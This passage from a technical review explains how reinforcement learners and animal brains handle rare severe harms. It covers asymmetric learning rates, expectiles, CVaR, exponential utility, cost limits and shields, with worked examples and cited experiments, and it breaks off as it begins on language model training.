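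The effect of severity is also largely untested. Tail dopamine responds more to louder tones and bigger monsters, but these experiments don't show whether the response keeps growing for far worse harms. If it levels off, the brain would treat a severe injury much like a moderate one, as a learner does when its designer clips large penalties. An animal also can't use this kind of signal to learn about a harm that kills it the first time, so it has to rely on caution it was born with or on warning signs that come before the harm.

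The rat study involved a rare loss, but the loss was four minutes without sugar, and the researchers didn't record or alter brain activity. They suggest that the brain might store extreme outcomes separately in the amygdala and the anterior insula, two regions linked to emotion, but none of these studies tested that. The experiments on mice give good evidence that brains use partly separate signals to learn about threats and rewards, but they don't show that this separation keeps a rare, severe harm from fading.

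## Learning more from bad surprises than from good ones

A designer who doesn't want to maintain a separate record of harm can keep one predictor and make it react more strongly to bad news. The learner uses one learning rate, α⁺, when an outcome is better than expected and a larger one, α⁻, when it is worse:

V ← V + α⁺(r − V) if r is above V

V ← V + α⁻(r − V) if r is below V

In this asymmetric update, a bad surprise is any reward lower than the learner expected, so a reward of 0 is a bad surprise if the learner expected 0.5. MaxPain instead sorts outcomes by whether the reward itself is negative.

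Neuneier and Mihatsch proposed this rule for Q-learning in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (1998) and published a fuller account in 2002. They wanted policies that avoid disastrous outcomes even when those outcomes are very rare. They objected to punishing large losses more heavily in the reward itself because this takes a lot of prior knowledge. Their rule has a single setting, κ, between −1 and 1. The rule multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, so κ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning and a positive κ makes the learner cautious.

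### Where the estimate settles

The estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward updates cancel out on average. For the risky action, an upward update of α⁺(1 − V) happens with probability 0.999 and a downward update of α⁻(V + L) with probability 0.001. If R is the ratio α⁻/α⁺, the two balance when

0.999(1 − V) = R × 0.001(V + L)

which gives

V = (0.999 − 0.001RL)/(0.999 + 0.001R)

With R = 1, this is the ordinary mean. With L = 500 and R = 1.6, it is 0.199, just below the safe action's 0.2. So weighting bad surprises 1.6 times as much as good ones is enough to make the learner choose the safe action.

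Statisticians call this balance point an expectile because it shares features with both expectations and quantiles. A quantile is the value that a chosen fraction of outcomes fall below, so it depends only on the order of the outcomes. An expectile also depends on how far the outcomes are from it. *Learning Rates for Kernel-Based Expectile Regression* (2017) points out that this makes it sensitive to extreme values. The 1% quantile of the risky action is 1 whether L is 50 or 2,000, because the harm is rarer than 1%, but the expectile falls steadily as L grows.

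Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that the asymmetric update converges to the expectile with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and independent and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, such as 1/n. They also show that the expectile appears in Faruk Gul's 1991 economic theory of disappointment, in which people judge each outcome against the value they had placed on the gamble.

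Their results imply that an expectile is an ordinary mean taken after multiplying the odds of every disappointing outcome by R. With R = 1.6, the learner values the risky action as if the probability of harm were 0.0016 instead of 0.001. The break-even probability for L = 500 is also 0.0016.

### One ratio for every gamble

Suppose the harm is smaller, with L = 50, but the designer still considers it unacceptable at one in 1,000. The risky action now has a mean of 0.949, and lowering its value to 0.2 takes a ratio R of about 16. The learner applies the same ratio to everything else, including a harmless coin flip that pays 0 or 1. The coin flip's value is 1/(1 + R), or about 0.06 when R is 16, so the learner also chooses the safe action over the coin flip.

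| Option | Mean | Value with R = 1.6 | Value with R = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coin flip between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.059 |
| Risky action, L = 50 | 0.949 | 0.918 | 0.196 |
| Risky action, L = 500 | 0.499 | 0.199 | −6.9 |
| Risky action, L = 2,000 | −1.001 | −2.2 | −30.5 |

A single ratio multiplies the odds of every disappointing outcome by the same factor, whether the outcome is a rare harm or ordinary noise, and this adds much more probability to common disappointments. At a ratio of 16, the harm's probability goes from 0.1% to 1.6%, while the chance of losing the coin flip goes from 50% to 94%. A designer who can identify the harm would do better to multiply its penalty by 16, which lowers the risky action's mean to 0.199 and leaves the coin flip's at 0.5. The asymmetric update is more useful when nobody can say in advance which outcomes are harmful,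 but it biases the learner against any action whose outcomes vary.

The problem gets worse over many steps, because the learner applies the ratio at each one. Without discounting, a learner with a ratio of 16 values ten coin flips in a row at ten times 0.059, or 0.59, so it chooses ten safe rewards worth 2 in total. But the flips yield 5 on average, and they yield less than 2 only about 1% of the time. If the learner applied the ratio once, to the total of all ten flips, it would value them at 3.28 and choose the flips. Good and bad flips partly cancel out in the total, but a learner that updates after every step gives extra weight to each bad flip before later flips can offset it.

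A large ratio also makes the value harder to estimate. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) gives an upper limit on the average squared error of an expectile estimated from samples. This limit grows with the square of R if the spread of outcomes around the expectile stays the same. In the running example with L = 50, estimating the value at a ratio of 16 takes about 240 times as many samples as estimating the mean equally precisely. This is a serious drawback for rare harms, which are already hard to sample.

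Neuneier and Mihatsch tested their rule on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash as it got higher. At each step, the learner chose whether to hold the stock or cash. As κ increased, it bought in fewer situations. At κ = 0.9, a ratio of 19, it bought in only five, and at κ = 1, where only the worst possible outcome counts, it never bought. Milder settings worked better. In 10,000 simulated runs at each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, all starting from a price where a crash was likely, the higher values reduced losses without significantly changing the distribution of gains. But because a crash was likely in that test, the learner had plenty of bad surprises to learn from.

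### Before the first harm and between harms

Until the first harm, the risky action never produces a bad surprise, so its estimate approaches 1 whether the ratio R is 1.6 or 16. If the designer raises R to 16 by cutting α⁺ from 0.1 to 0.00625, a learner whose estimate starts at 0 takes 36 tries instead of 3 to rank the risky action above the safe one. This delay is short compared with the harm's frequency of once in 1,000 tries.

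The learner's behavior after a harm depends heavily on which of the two learning rates the designer changes. If L = 500 and both rates start at the ordinary 0.1, raising α⁻ to 0.16 makes the harm lower the estimate by 80 instead of 50, but the learner then needs only 44 clean repeats to rank the risky action first again, compared with 40 before. If it keeps taking the risky action, the estimate still averages 0.199 over the long run, as the formula predicts, but is above 0.2 about 96% of the time.

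Lowering α⁺ has a larger effect, because good surprises erase the harm from the estimate. With α⁻ at 0.1 and α⁺ at 0.001, a learner whose estimate was 1 before the harm needs 4,136 clean repeats. But the ratio of α⁻ to α⁺ is then 100, so the learner values the coin flip at only 0.01. A separate threat signal can preserve the effect of a harm for as long without lowering the value of the coin flip, because a reward of 0 isn't a harm and doesn't affect the signal.

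### Mice, learning agents and a robot predator

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with learning agents at avoiding a predator. The thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water, while a robot chased them and hit them with a puff of air if it caught them. The agents did the same task in a simulated copy of the arena, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught. They used TDMPC-2, a method that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it.

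The mice reached the goal without being caught 86% of the time and the agents about 80%, but they went about it very differently.

| Behaviour | Mice | Standard agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21% |
| Runs that mostly followed the wall | about 70% | 0% |
| Runs that began with a wait near the entrance | 28% | 0% |
| Average steps per run | 14.0 | 7.1 |

The agents headed straight for the goal, even when that took them close to the predator. They usually needed several air puffs before they changed their behaviour, whereas a single encounter made the mice avoid the robot from then on.

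Han and colleagues describe the agents as lacking an instinct for self-preservation. The rewards explain at least part of this. If staying out of the arena is worth 0, rewards of 1 and −1 make a crossing worthwhile whenever the chance of being caught is below 50%. Han and colleagues made the two equal in size because water and air puffs are both fairly mild, but a mouse may well treat a pursuer as a threat to its life.

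To make the agents more cautious, they changed the replay memory in two ways. They fixed the share of bad experiences in each training batch, and 50% worked best in tests of 5,000 steps. They also multiplied the penalty in each bad experience by 200 when the agent replayed it. Smaller factors had limited effects, and larger ones slowed training without much benefit. In the longer experiments, they relied mainly on multiplying the penalty.

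With bad experiences amplified by 200, the agents took more varied routes and began to follow the walls, but they still didn't wait at the entrance. Han and colleagues first tried to get them to wait by penalising every surprising situation. This failed and also undid some of the gains from amplification. They suggest that the penalty discouraged good changes, such as moving from danger to safety, along with bad ones. A single ratio has a similar problem because it doesn't distinguish harmless disappointments from dangerous ones.

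A more selective penalty worked better. The agent marked down situations in which its possible actions differed widely in value, which happened when the predator appeared or came close. With both this penalty and the amplified memory, agents waited in 32% of runs and took 13.9 steps on average. The overlap between the places they and the mice visited rose from 21% to 86%. The agents still never matched the mice that hugged the wall for an entire run, and the results were sensitive to the size of the penalty.

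These figures measure how closely the agents resembled mice, not how safe they were. The overlap, for example, shows which places both visited but not how often. Being caught was also common, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare harms.

Unlike an asymmetric update, amplified replay acts only on experiences that the designer has labelled as bad, so it would not affect the coin flip. But a factor of 200 drastically changes the objective. In the arena, it lowers the acceptable chance of being caught from 50% to about 0.5%. In the running example, it would make the learner reject the risky action for any L above about 4, even though the true mean at L = 4 is 0.995. Filling half of each batch with harms has a similar effect unless the learner reweights them, as importance sampling does.

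### Asymmetric learning in people

People also seem to learn at different speeds from good and bad surprises, though this varies a lot from person to person. In *Neural prediction errors reveal a risk-sensitive reinforcement-learning process in the human brain*, Niv, Edlund and colleagues had volunteers learn about options with equal average rewards but different spreads. According to the review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises fitted their choices best, and people who avoided risk tended to learn faster from bad surprises than from good ones.

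*DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans* (Arkadir, Radulescu and colleagues, 2016) tested the link between learning and risk in people with a rare genetic movement disorder. In rodents with the same mutation, connections in a brain region involved in learning strengthen too easily and weaken too little. The researchers therefore predicted that patients would learn more from good surprises, relative to bad ones, and take more risks. They gave 13 patients and 13 healthy people repeated choices between a sure 5 cents and an even chance of 0 or 10 cents, and participants had to learn these payoffs from experience. The patients gambled 44% of the time and the healthy group 25%.

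At the average fitted settings, the healthy group learned about twice as much from bad surprises as from good ones, while the patients learned about equally from both. A learner with a ratio of 2 would value the gamble at 3.3 cents, which would explain why most healthy people preferred the sure 5 cents. The groups were small, and the two-rate model fitted significantly better than a single rate for only 16 of the 26 participants.

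In *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain*, Jepma, Roy and colleagues (2022) used painful heat instead of money. On each of 144 trials, volunteers chose between two options whose chances of causing pain kept changing. In the placebo group, the learning rate was 0.72 after pain and 0.32 after avoiding it. When Jepma and colleagues applied the same model to 23 people from an earlier experiment, the two rates were closer, at 0.62 and 0.44, and the difference between them was less certain.

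Of two other groups, one took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and the other took naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors. Both drugs left the learning rate for received pain unchanged but raised the rate for avoided pain to about the same level. Brain scans also linked the two kinds of surprise to different regions. Jepma and colleagues conclude that people learn about threat and safety through separate systems. But the drugs had no detectable effect on the brain signals for either kind of surprise, so the scans don't explain how the drugs changed learning.

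Even with a higher learning rate for pain, people can soon stop expecting it. In this model, someone who expects no pain and then feels it raises the expected chance of pain to 72%. After six painless choices of the same option, that estimate falls below 10%. This quick decline suits a task in which the risks keep shifting and pain occurs on about 40% of trials. With the same two rates and L = 500, a learner in the running example would rank the risky action first again after 16 repeats without harm.

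### Habits that look like asymmetric learning

Researchers infer learning rates from people's choices, so their estimates can be wrong if their model omits something else that affects those choices. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated people who learned equally from good and bad surprises but tended to repeat their previous choices whatever the outcome. When they fitted a model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises but no tendency to repeat choices, the estimated rate was wrongly higher for good surprises. This tendency is easy to confuse with discounting bad news, because someone who discounts bad news also keeps repeating the same choice.

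They then ran an online experiment with 143 people in each of two versions. Fitting the two-rate model again showed an apparent bias towards good or confirming news, but the bias disappeared once they added a term for habit that covered several past choices. The asymmetry remained after this correction in only one of two existing datasets that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of asymmetric learning.

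The models that Jepma and colleagues compared had no term for habit. A habit of repeating choices makes people appear to learn more from good surprises, but they found the opposite, so habit probably made the measured difference between 0.72 and 0.32 smaller. However, a tendency to switch choices regardless of the outcome could produce a false difference in that direction.

Strong avoidance can also come from how much people dislike a bad outcome rather than how fast they learn about it. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, Yamamori, Robinson and colleagues (2023) had several hundred people choose between a safe option and one that paid more often but sometimes played a scream. People who felt more anxious during the task avoided the second option more, even though it cost them money. The best model had separate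 learning rates for reward and punishment, but greater sensitivity to punishment relative to reward explained the anxious avoidance. The result held in a second, larger group. In a learning program, this sensitivity would correspond to a larger penalty, which is easier to aim at a particular harm than faster learning from every bad surprise.

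## Objectives and limits that count the worst outcomes

An asymmetric update changes how a learner responds to unexpected outcomes, but the learner still keeps only one number per action. A value of 0.499 could describe an action that reliably pays about half a point or one that usually pays 1 and occasionally loses 500. A learner that estimates the whole distribution of outcomes can distinguish the two, so its designer can rank actions by their worst outcomes or set a limit on those outcomes.

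### Learning the distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the range of returns an action can produce, where a return is the total reward over an episode. One common approach is to learn quantiles. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe an update of this kind. For the quantile at level τ, with estimate q and learning rate α, the simplest version is

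q ← q + ατ if the outcome is at or above q

q ← q − α(1 − τ) if the outcome is below q

When a learner estimates the 5% quantile with learning rate α, each outcome above the estimate raises it by 0.05α and each outcome below lowers it by 0.95α. These changes balance when one outcome in 20 falls below the estimate. A learner that tracks many quantiles at once approximates the whole distribution, and the average of those quantiles approximates the mean. In a problem with many steps, the learner replaces the outcome with the reward plus a discounted, randomly chosen quantile of the next state's value.

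This method can miss a rare harm that a plain average would include. Suppose a learner in the running example tracks 100 quantiles, at 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%. Because the harm makes up only 0.1% of outcomes, every quantile settles at 1. Their average is therefore also 1, although the true mean with L = 500 is 0.499. With 1,000 quantiles, the lowest is at 0.05% and should settle at −500, which would make the average correct.

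The estimate gets there slowly, because the size of each step doesn't depend on the size of the harm. With a learning rate of 0.1, one harm lowers the estimate of the lowest quantile by about 0.1, and the next 999 ordinary rewards undo half of that. So it takes about ten million tries for the estimate to fall from 1 to −500. Some versions of the rule speed this up by taking larger steps after larger errors.

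### Three ways to weigh bad outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean outcome within the worst chosen fraction of cases. If q(u) is the quantile at level u, the CVaR for the worst fraction τ is

CVaR(τ) = (1/τ) × the integral of q(u) from 0 to τ

In a million rounds of the risky action with L = 500, the worst 1% are 10,000 rounds, with 1,000 harms and 9,000 ordinary rewards. Their mean is (−500,000 + 9,000)/10,000 = −49.1. For the worst 5%, the mean is the −9.0 mentioned earlier. The safe action gives 0.2 in both cases, so a learner that maximises CVaR chooses it at either level, and at any other level below about 63%.

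Many papers define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the quantile. This gives the same answer when outcomes vary continuously, but not in this example. The 1% quantile of the risky action is 1, so every round is at or below it and the average is 0.499 again.

Exponential utility uses every outcome but gives large losses much more weight. It scores an action by

(1/β) × ln E[exp(βR)]

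where R is the return and E is the mean over possible outcomes. A negative β makes the learner cautious. When β is close to zero, the score is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. A worst-case objective goes further and ranks actions by the lowest outcome they can produce, however unlikely it is.

| Option | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 1% | Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | Worst case |
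|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coin flip between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.499 | 0 |
| Risky action, L = 50 | 0.949 | −0.02 | −4.1 | 0.933 | −50 |
| Risky action, L = 500 | 0.499 | −9.0 | −49.1 | −12.9 | −500 |
| Risky action, L = 2,000 | −1.001 | −39.0 | −199.1 | −1,309 | −2,000 |

Applied to single rounds, CVaR rejects the harmless coin flip because the worst 5% of flips all pay 0. Exponential utility hardly changes the coin flip's value, since a loss has much effect only when its size is comparable to 1/|β|, here 100. It therefore separates ordinary variation from disaster better than CVaR does, but the designer has to choose β to suit the size of the disaster. At β = −0.01, the learner still accepts the risky action when L = 50. The worst-case objective needs no probabilities, but it would reject the risky action even if the harm came once in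 a trillion rounds.

### The 2026 exponential-utility method

Jonnalagadda and colleagues built a learner around exponential utility. They suggest measuring the mean and variance of the returns from an ordinary policy, then setting β to the absolute value of the mean divided by the variance, multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. For the risky action with L = 500, the most cautious multiplier, −1, gives β = −0.002. This is just enough, because the learner prefers the safe action once β is below about −0.00175, but a multiplier of −0.5 is not. The rule also fails when the measured variance is zero, as it is for a learner that has never encountered the harm.

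Their method applies exponential utility at every step. The value of a situation is its reward plus a discounted score for the next situation, computed with the formula above. They prove that exactly one set of values satisfies this rule, although these values differ somewhat from the score of the whole return. Computing the exponential average directly is numerically unstable, so the method approximates it with a learned model of what happens next. To improve the policy, it tries shifting all the policy's settings slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then moves them towards whichever scored better.

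In CliffWalking, a small grid world where the learner must walk past a cliff, the cautious version stayed farthest from the edge. Its routes averaged 17.0 steps, versus 15.5 for the neutral version. Three learners that used CVaR at the 10% level kept no consistent distance from the cliff. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the cautious learner, using only glucose readings, kept an adult patient's blood glucose stable, while a standard learner lowered it to a fatal level.

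The method did less well at managing a portfolio of American shares. Jonnalagadda and colleagues trained it on prices from 2013 to 2019, chose its settings using prices from 2020, and tested it on prices from 2021 to 2023.

| Method | Total return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | +22% | 23.1% |
| Distributional learner with CVaR | +47% | 19.1% |

The CVaR learner earned more and had the smaller fall. Every cautious setting of β made money, while every neutral or risk-seeking one lost at least half. But more caution didn't steadily reduce risk. The largest fall rose from 13.4% at β = −0.05 to 24.9% at the more cautious β = −0.10. Jonnalagadda and colleagues say they aimed for a simpler method with one adjustable setting, not the best results.

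### One round or the whole run

As with asymmetric updates, the coin flip looks bad only when the learner scores each round separately. Over 100 rounds, the worst 5% of coin-flip totals average about 40, twice the safe action's total of 20. The risky action with L = 500 still looks bad. Its worst 5% of totals average about −449, because nearly 10% of 100-round runs include a harm.

Longer runs reverse this ranking. Over 100,000 rounds, unlucky learners have only about 120 harms instead of the expected 100. The worst 5% of totals for the risky action average about 39,000, against 20,000 for the safe action. A learner that maximises the CVaR of that total therefore chooses the risky action and causes about 100 harms. This is reasonable if one actor can absorb all the losses, but not if each harm falls on a different person or a single harm is ruinous. The designer has to choose the period over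 which rewards are totalled, as well as the fraction of worst outcomes to average.

Scoring whole runs also makes learning harder. A learner that maximises a mean can judge each step from the rewards still to come, but under CVaR the best next action may depend on how the run has gone so far. Rojas and Lee (2024), in *Burning RED*, describe the usual solution, which relies on another formula for CVaR:

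CVaR(τ) = the largest value, over all b, of b − E[max(b − R, 0)]/τ

The best b is the boundary of the tail. To find it, the learner tries different values of b and solves a complete learning problem for each, keeping track of the reward so far. One shortcut is to learn the distribution of returns and choose the action with the best CVaR at each step. Rojas and Lee note that a published method of this kind finds neither the best policy for whole runs nor the best one for step-by-step caution.

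Their own method estimates the boundary during learning, so it avoids the repeated searches. It applies to tasks that continue indefinitely, and it measures the CVaR of single rewards rather than totals. By that measure, the coin flip is worth 0 however many times the learner plays it.

### Batches without a harm

All these objectives need samples from the tail. If a learner collects 400 rounds of the risky action before each update, the chance that none includes the harm is 0.999^400, or 67%. So in about two batches out of three, the worst 5% consists of 20 rewards of 1, and the measured CVaR is 1. When a batch contains one harm, the measured CVaR is about −24 instead of the true −9.0. Exponential utility has the same problem. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that a score computed directly from a sample tends to be too optimistic when β is negative.

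*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) studies the standard way to train a policy for CVaR, which is to run a batch of episodes, keep only the worst few per cent and adjust the policy to improve on those. At the 5% level, this method discards 380 episodes from each of the paper's batches of 400, including all the most successful ones.

Suppose a learner in the running example takes each action in half of the 400 rounds in a batch. In 82% of batches, none of the 200 risky choices leads to harm, and the worst 5% of rounds are all safe choices. If the safe reward varies a little around 0.2, these batches push the learner away from the safe action. A batch with a harm pushes much harder toward the safe action, but only 18% of batches contain one.

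Greenberg and colleagues call the neglect of good episodes "blindness to success". They showed it in a maze with a short path and a long one. Reaching the target earned 16 points, and each step lost a point, up to a total of 32. An agent on the short path had a 20% chance of meeting a guard, who took 32 points on average. The short path has the better mean, but the long path has the better CVaR.

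The standard method learned neither path. During training, the learner took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst episodes had all wandered without reaching the guard or the target, and scored −32. The method learns from differences in score among the worst episodes, so it had nothing to learn from in those batches. Greenberg and colleagues prove that more training rarely helps. If the worst 25% of outcomes are identical and the learner trains on the worst 5% of 400 episodes, its chance of getting out of this state within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

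The remedy has two parts. The learner first trains on whole batches, so that it learns what success looks like, and then gradually narrows its focus to the worst few per cent. The simulator also makes dangerous conditions more common, and importance sampling weights correct for the change. In the maze, the learner took the short path with gradual narrowing alone, and it failed to learn from successes with extra danger alone. It learned the long path when it trained with both.

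Another test used a driving task in which the car ahead braked hard in about 4% of episodes. The method lowered the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% and avoided the rare collisions that an ordinary learner had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the ordinary learner even on CVaR.

The remedy requires some control over training conditions, so the designer must already know roughly where danger comes from. Greenberg and colleagues also kept the weights between 1/5 and 5 for stability. In the running example, a harm that the simulator produces half the time should have a weight of 0.002, so a floor of 1/5 would give it 100 times the influence it should have.

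### Using the whole batch

Later methods try to learn from the good episodes as well. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but replace any return above a cap with the cap itself, then maximise the ordinary mean of the capped returns. They prove that if the cap equals the τ-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns, the policy with the highest capped mean also has the highest CVaR.

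In the running example, the best CVaR policy always takes the safe action, so the right cap is 0.2. With L = 500, this cap lowers the risky action's mean from 0.499 to −0.3, below the safe action's 0.2. Normally nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the method estimates it from the current policy's returns. If that policy almost always takes the risky action, its 5% quantile is 1. A cap of 1 changes nothing, so the learner continues to prefer the risky action. Even a cap of 0.2 doesn't help until the first harm occurs, because until then both actions appear to pay exactly 0.2.

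Mead and colleagues also let the designer set a minimum for the cap. In a harder version of the guarded maze, all six of their training runs found the long path, compared with two of six for a version of PPO that trained only on the worst episodes. But the maze results depended strongly on the minimum. The theoretically correct value led learners to the short path, while a lower value gave them more freedom to explore.

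Luo and Delage keep the standard CVaR method but add a second estimate of the same objective, built from quantiles. The learner can update the quantiles after every step of every episode, so successful episodes contribute too. In their tests, the combined method learned much faster than CVaR training alone and consistently outperformed other recent methods. However, a batch with no harm still contains no information about the harm's size.

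A learned model can predict bad outcomes that the learner has not yet experienced in the real task. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) first trained a group of predictive models in varied simulations where failures did no damage. In a new environment, the learner used the models to predict many possible results of each plan and scored the plan by the worst half. Another version subtracted a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of catastrophe. The models' predictions differ more in unfamiliar conditions, which makes the worst predictions worse and the learner more careful before anything has gone wrong. In four tasks, including driving a wider car than any in training, this method earned more reward with fewer failures than standard learners. But the simulations must include the relevant kind of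 catastrophe, or the models have no basis for predicting it.

### Extending a thin tail

When an objective counts only a very small fraction of the worst outcomes, even a large batch contains few relevant samples. For example, the worst 0.2% of 2,000 episodes is only four episodes. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses extreme value theory to estimate the tail from a larger number of moderately bad outcomes. Jones and colleagues also used this theory to forecast harmful answers from language models.

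The method counts costs as positive numbers and works in three steps. It chooses a threshold u that a fair number of costs exceed. It then measures how far each of these costs is above u and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Finally, it extends the curve to the part of the tail that matters. If s is the fraction of costs above u divided by the fraction in the chosen tail, the mean cost in that tail is

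u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ)

Suppose 10% of 2,000 costs exceed a threshold of 10, and the fit gives σ = 5 and ξ = 0.4. For the worst 0.2%, s is 50 and the formula gives a mean cost of about 97. This estimate uses 200 costs instead of only the four worst. But it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If ξ were 0.6, the estimate would be about 220.

Davar and colleagues tested the method on artificial costs that followed the assumed curve exactly. It found the best policy faster than a method that averaged the four worst costs, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier. They then used it to decide how much of a certain risk a bank should offset after selling a stock option. The goal was to minimise the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. Simulations of a million cases at each of several settings put the best share at about 60%. Learning from only 1,000 or 10,000 cases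 at a time, neither method reached this answer exactly, but the new method came closer than plain averaging, especially with 1,000.

The policies in these tests had only one adjustable setting. The method re-estimates the tail after a small change to each setting, which would be far too slow for a neural network with thousands of them. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, October 2026) avoids this by writing the tail estimate as a formula that standard software can differentiate with respect to all the network's settings at once. If the curve doesn't fit the costs well, the program goes back to averaging the worst costs.

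They trained networks to hedge an option on a stock whose price occasionally jumped sharply, again minimising the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. The table compares the resulting losses, with profits shown as negative numbers.

| Test | Measure | Trained on the worst samples | Trained on the fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary simulations | Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| | Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
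| 3,000 extreme simulations | Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| | Largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

In the extreme simulations, where the option's payout was among the highest 0.1%, the network trained on the fitted tail lost 43% less on average. Its advantage was clear whether training used 50,000 or 400,000 simulations.

The 43% figure comes from the cases that were worst for a bank that did no hedging, which aren't necessarily the worst for either network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading it as a reduction in overall risk. In an earlier comparison over four training runs, the two networks' average losses in their own worst 0.1% of cases were about the same by the end of training. The fitted tail mainly made early training faster and steadier.

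Like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, this method can't help in the running example, which has no moderately bad outcomes.

### Limits on a separate cost

Instead of folding harm into the objective, a designer can count it as a separate cost and set a limit. The usual problem is to maximise mean reward while keeping mean cost at or below some level d. A common method gives the learner a reward minus λ times the cost and adjusts the multiplier λ after each batch:

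λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured mean cost − d))

Here η sets the speed of adjustment. The multiplier rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

In the running example with L = 500, suppose a harmful round has a cost of 500 and no reward. The risky action then has a mean reward of 0.999 and a mean cost of 0.5. A limit of d = 0.6 allows it in every round. A limit of 0.1 still allows it in a fifth of all rounds, because the safe rounds lower the average cost. The two actions are equally attractive when the multiplier λ is about 1.6, which makes each harm count as 799, the break-even loss found earlier. But λ falls while the learner takes the safe action, until the risky action becomes more attractive again.

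A limit on mean cost, like the expected-harm metric of Chen and colleagues, can't distinguish the risky action from one that has a cost of 0.5 in every round. If the designer limits the mean cost of the worst 5% of rounds to 1, the steady action passes with 0.5, but the risky action fails with 10 because fewer harmless rounds dilute the average.

The tail limit still applies to an average over the tail. When the harm is rarer than the chosen fraction, the mean cost of the tail is the overall mean cost divided by that fraction, so a limit of 1 on the worst 5% is the same as a limit of 0.05 on the overall mean. A learner can meet this limit by taking the risky action in 10% of rounds and the other action in the rest. To forbid the risky action entirely, the designer needs a rule about the action itself.

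### Lava and shields

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) compared both kinds of limit with such a rule. In its LavaGrid task, a learner crosses a grid to a goal worth 10 points. About 94% of episodes contain no lava. In the rest, some squares contain lava, and stepping on one subtracts 1,000 points and ends the episode. The learner can't see the lava, only a label for its current arrangement, so it has to find out which squares contain lava under each label.

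One of the learners, WCSAC, limited the CVaR of its cost. Shperberg and colleagues ran it at a more cautious and a less cautious setting, and at both it soon almost stopped moving. It had the lowest rate of mistakes of all the methods but almost never reached the goal. Plain PPO, with no safety limit, also stopped moving in most runs. The rewards partly explain why the learners stopped. Ignoring the points for each step, crossing is worthwhile only if the chance of stepping in lava is below about 1%, and a learner that doesn't yet know the labels may face a higher risk. The tail limit may therefore not be the main reason WCSAC stopped. One method that limited mean cost, constrained policy optimization, learned a good but imperfect policy.

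A shield is a filter that stops a policy from taking certain actions. In this case it was a table of every combination of situation and action that had led to catastrophe. Before each move, the program set the probability of any action listed for the current situation to zero and scaled up the remaining probabilities so they added up to 1. If every action was blocked, a default policy took over.

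PPO with the shield was the only method to learn the best policy. It never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. When ten learners shared a table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than learners with separate tables. In a version with several possible goals, all the methods without a shield stopped moving.

The shield's record doesn't fade, and later rewards can't outweigh it. But it starts empty, so it can't prevent the first mistake of each kind. LavaGrid has about 2 × 10^25 possible arrangements of lava, and the learner could make a new mistake in each. The method works because a few arrangements account for most of the danger. Very rare arrangements share a single label, so the learner can't tell them apart.

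The table also depends on identifying the action that caused the catastrophe. In LavaGrid, the environment reports it immediately. After a car crash, the decisive mistake may have come many steps earlier, and Shperberg and colleagues suggest replaying the crash in a simulator or asking experts to investigate. The table also doesn't record how often an action causes harm, so an action that causes harm once in 1,000 tries would be treated the same as one that always does. In the running example, the first harm would put the risky action in the table permanently, even when L = 500 and the action is better on average.

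A shield can also be a neural network trained on past catastrophes, which could detect similar dangers before the learner encounters them. The safety predictor on Ju and colleagues' four-legged robot works similarly. Shperberg and colleagues note that a learned shield can block safe actions and let a known mistake through, so they suggest combining it with a table that would guarantee known mistakes don't recur. The network would still have to catch mistakes the learner hasn't made before.

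## Rare harmful outputs in language model training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, each token is an action and the text so far is the situation. During reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts and receives one reward for each finished answer. The reward comes either from a program that checks the answer, as with a maths problem, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

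In the running example, the risky action caused harm by chance, so a learner could avoid the harm only by giving up the action. Here, the harmful answer is itself the action, so the language model can stop giving it and keep all its good answers. The average reward is therefore highest when the failure never happens, whether L is 500 or 2,000. But training pushes the model away from failures more weakly as they become rarer.

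### Learning from sampled answers

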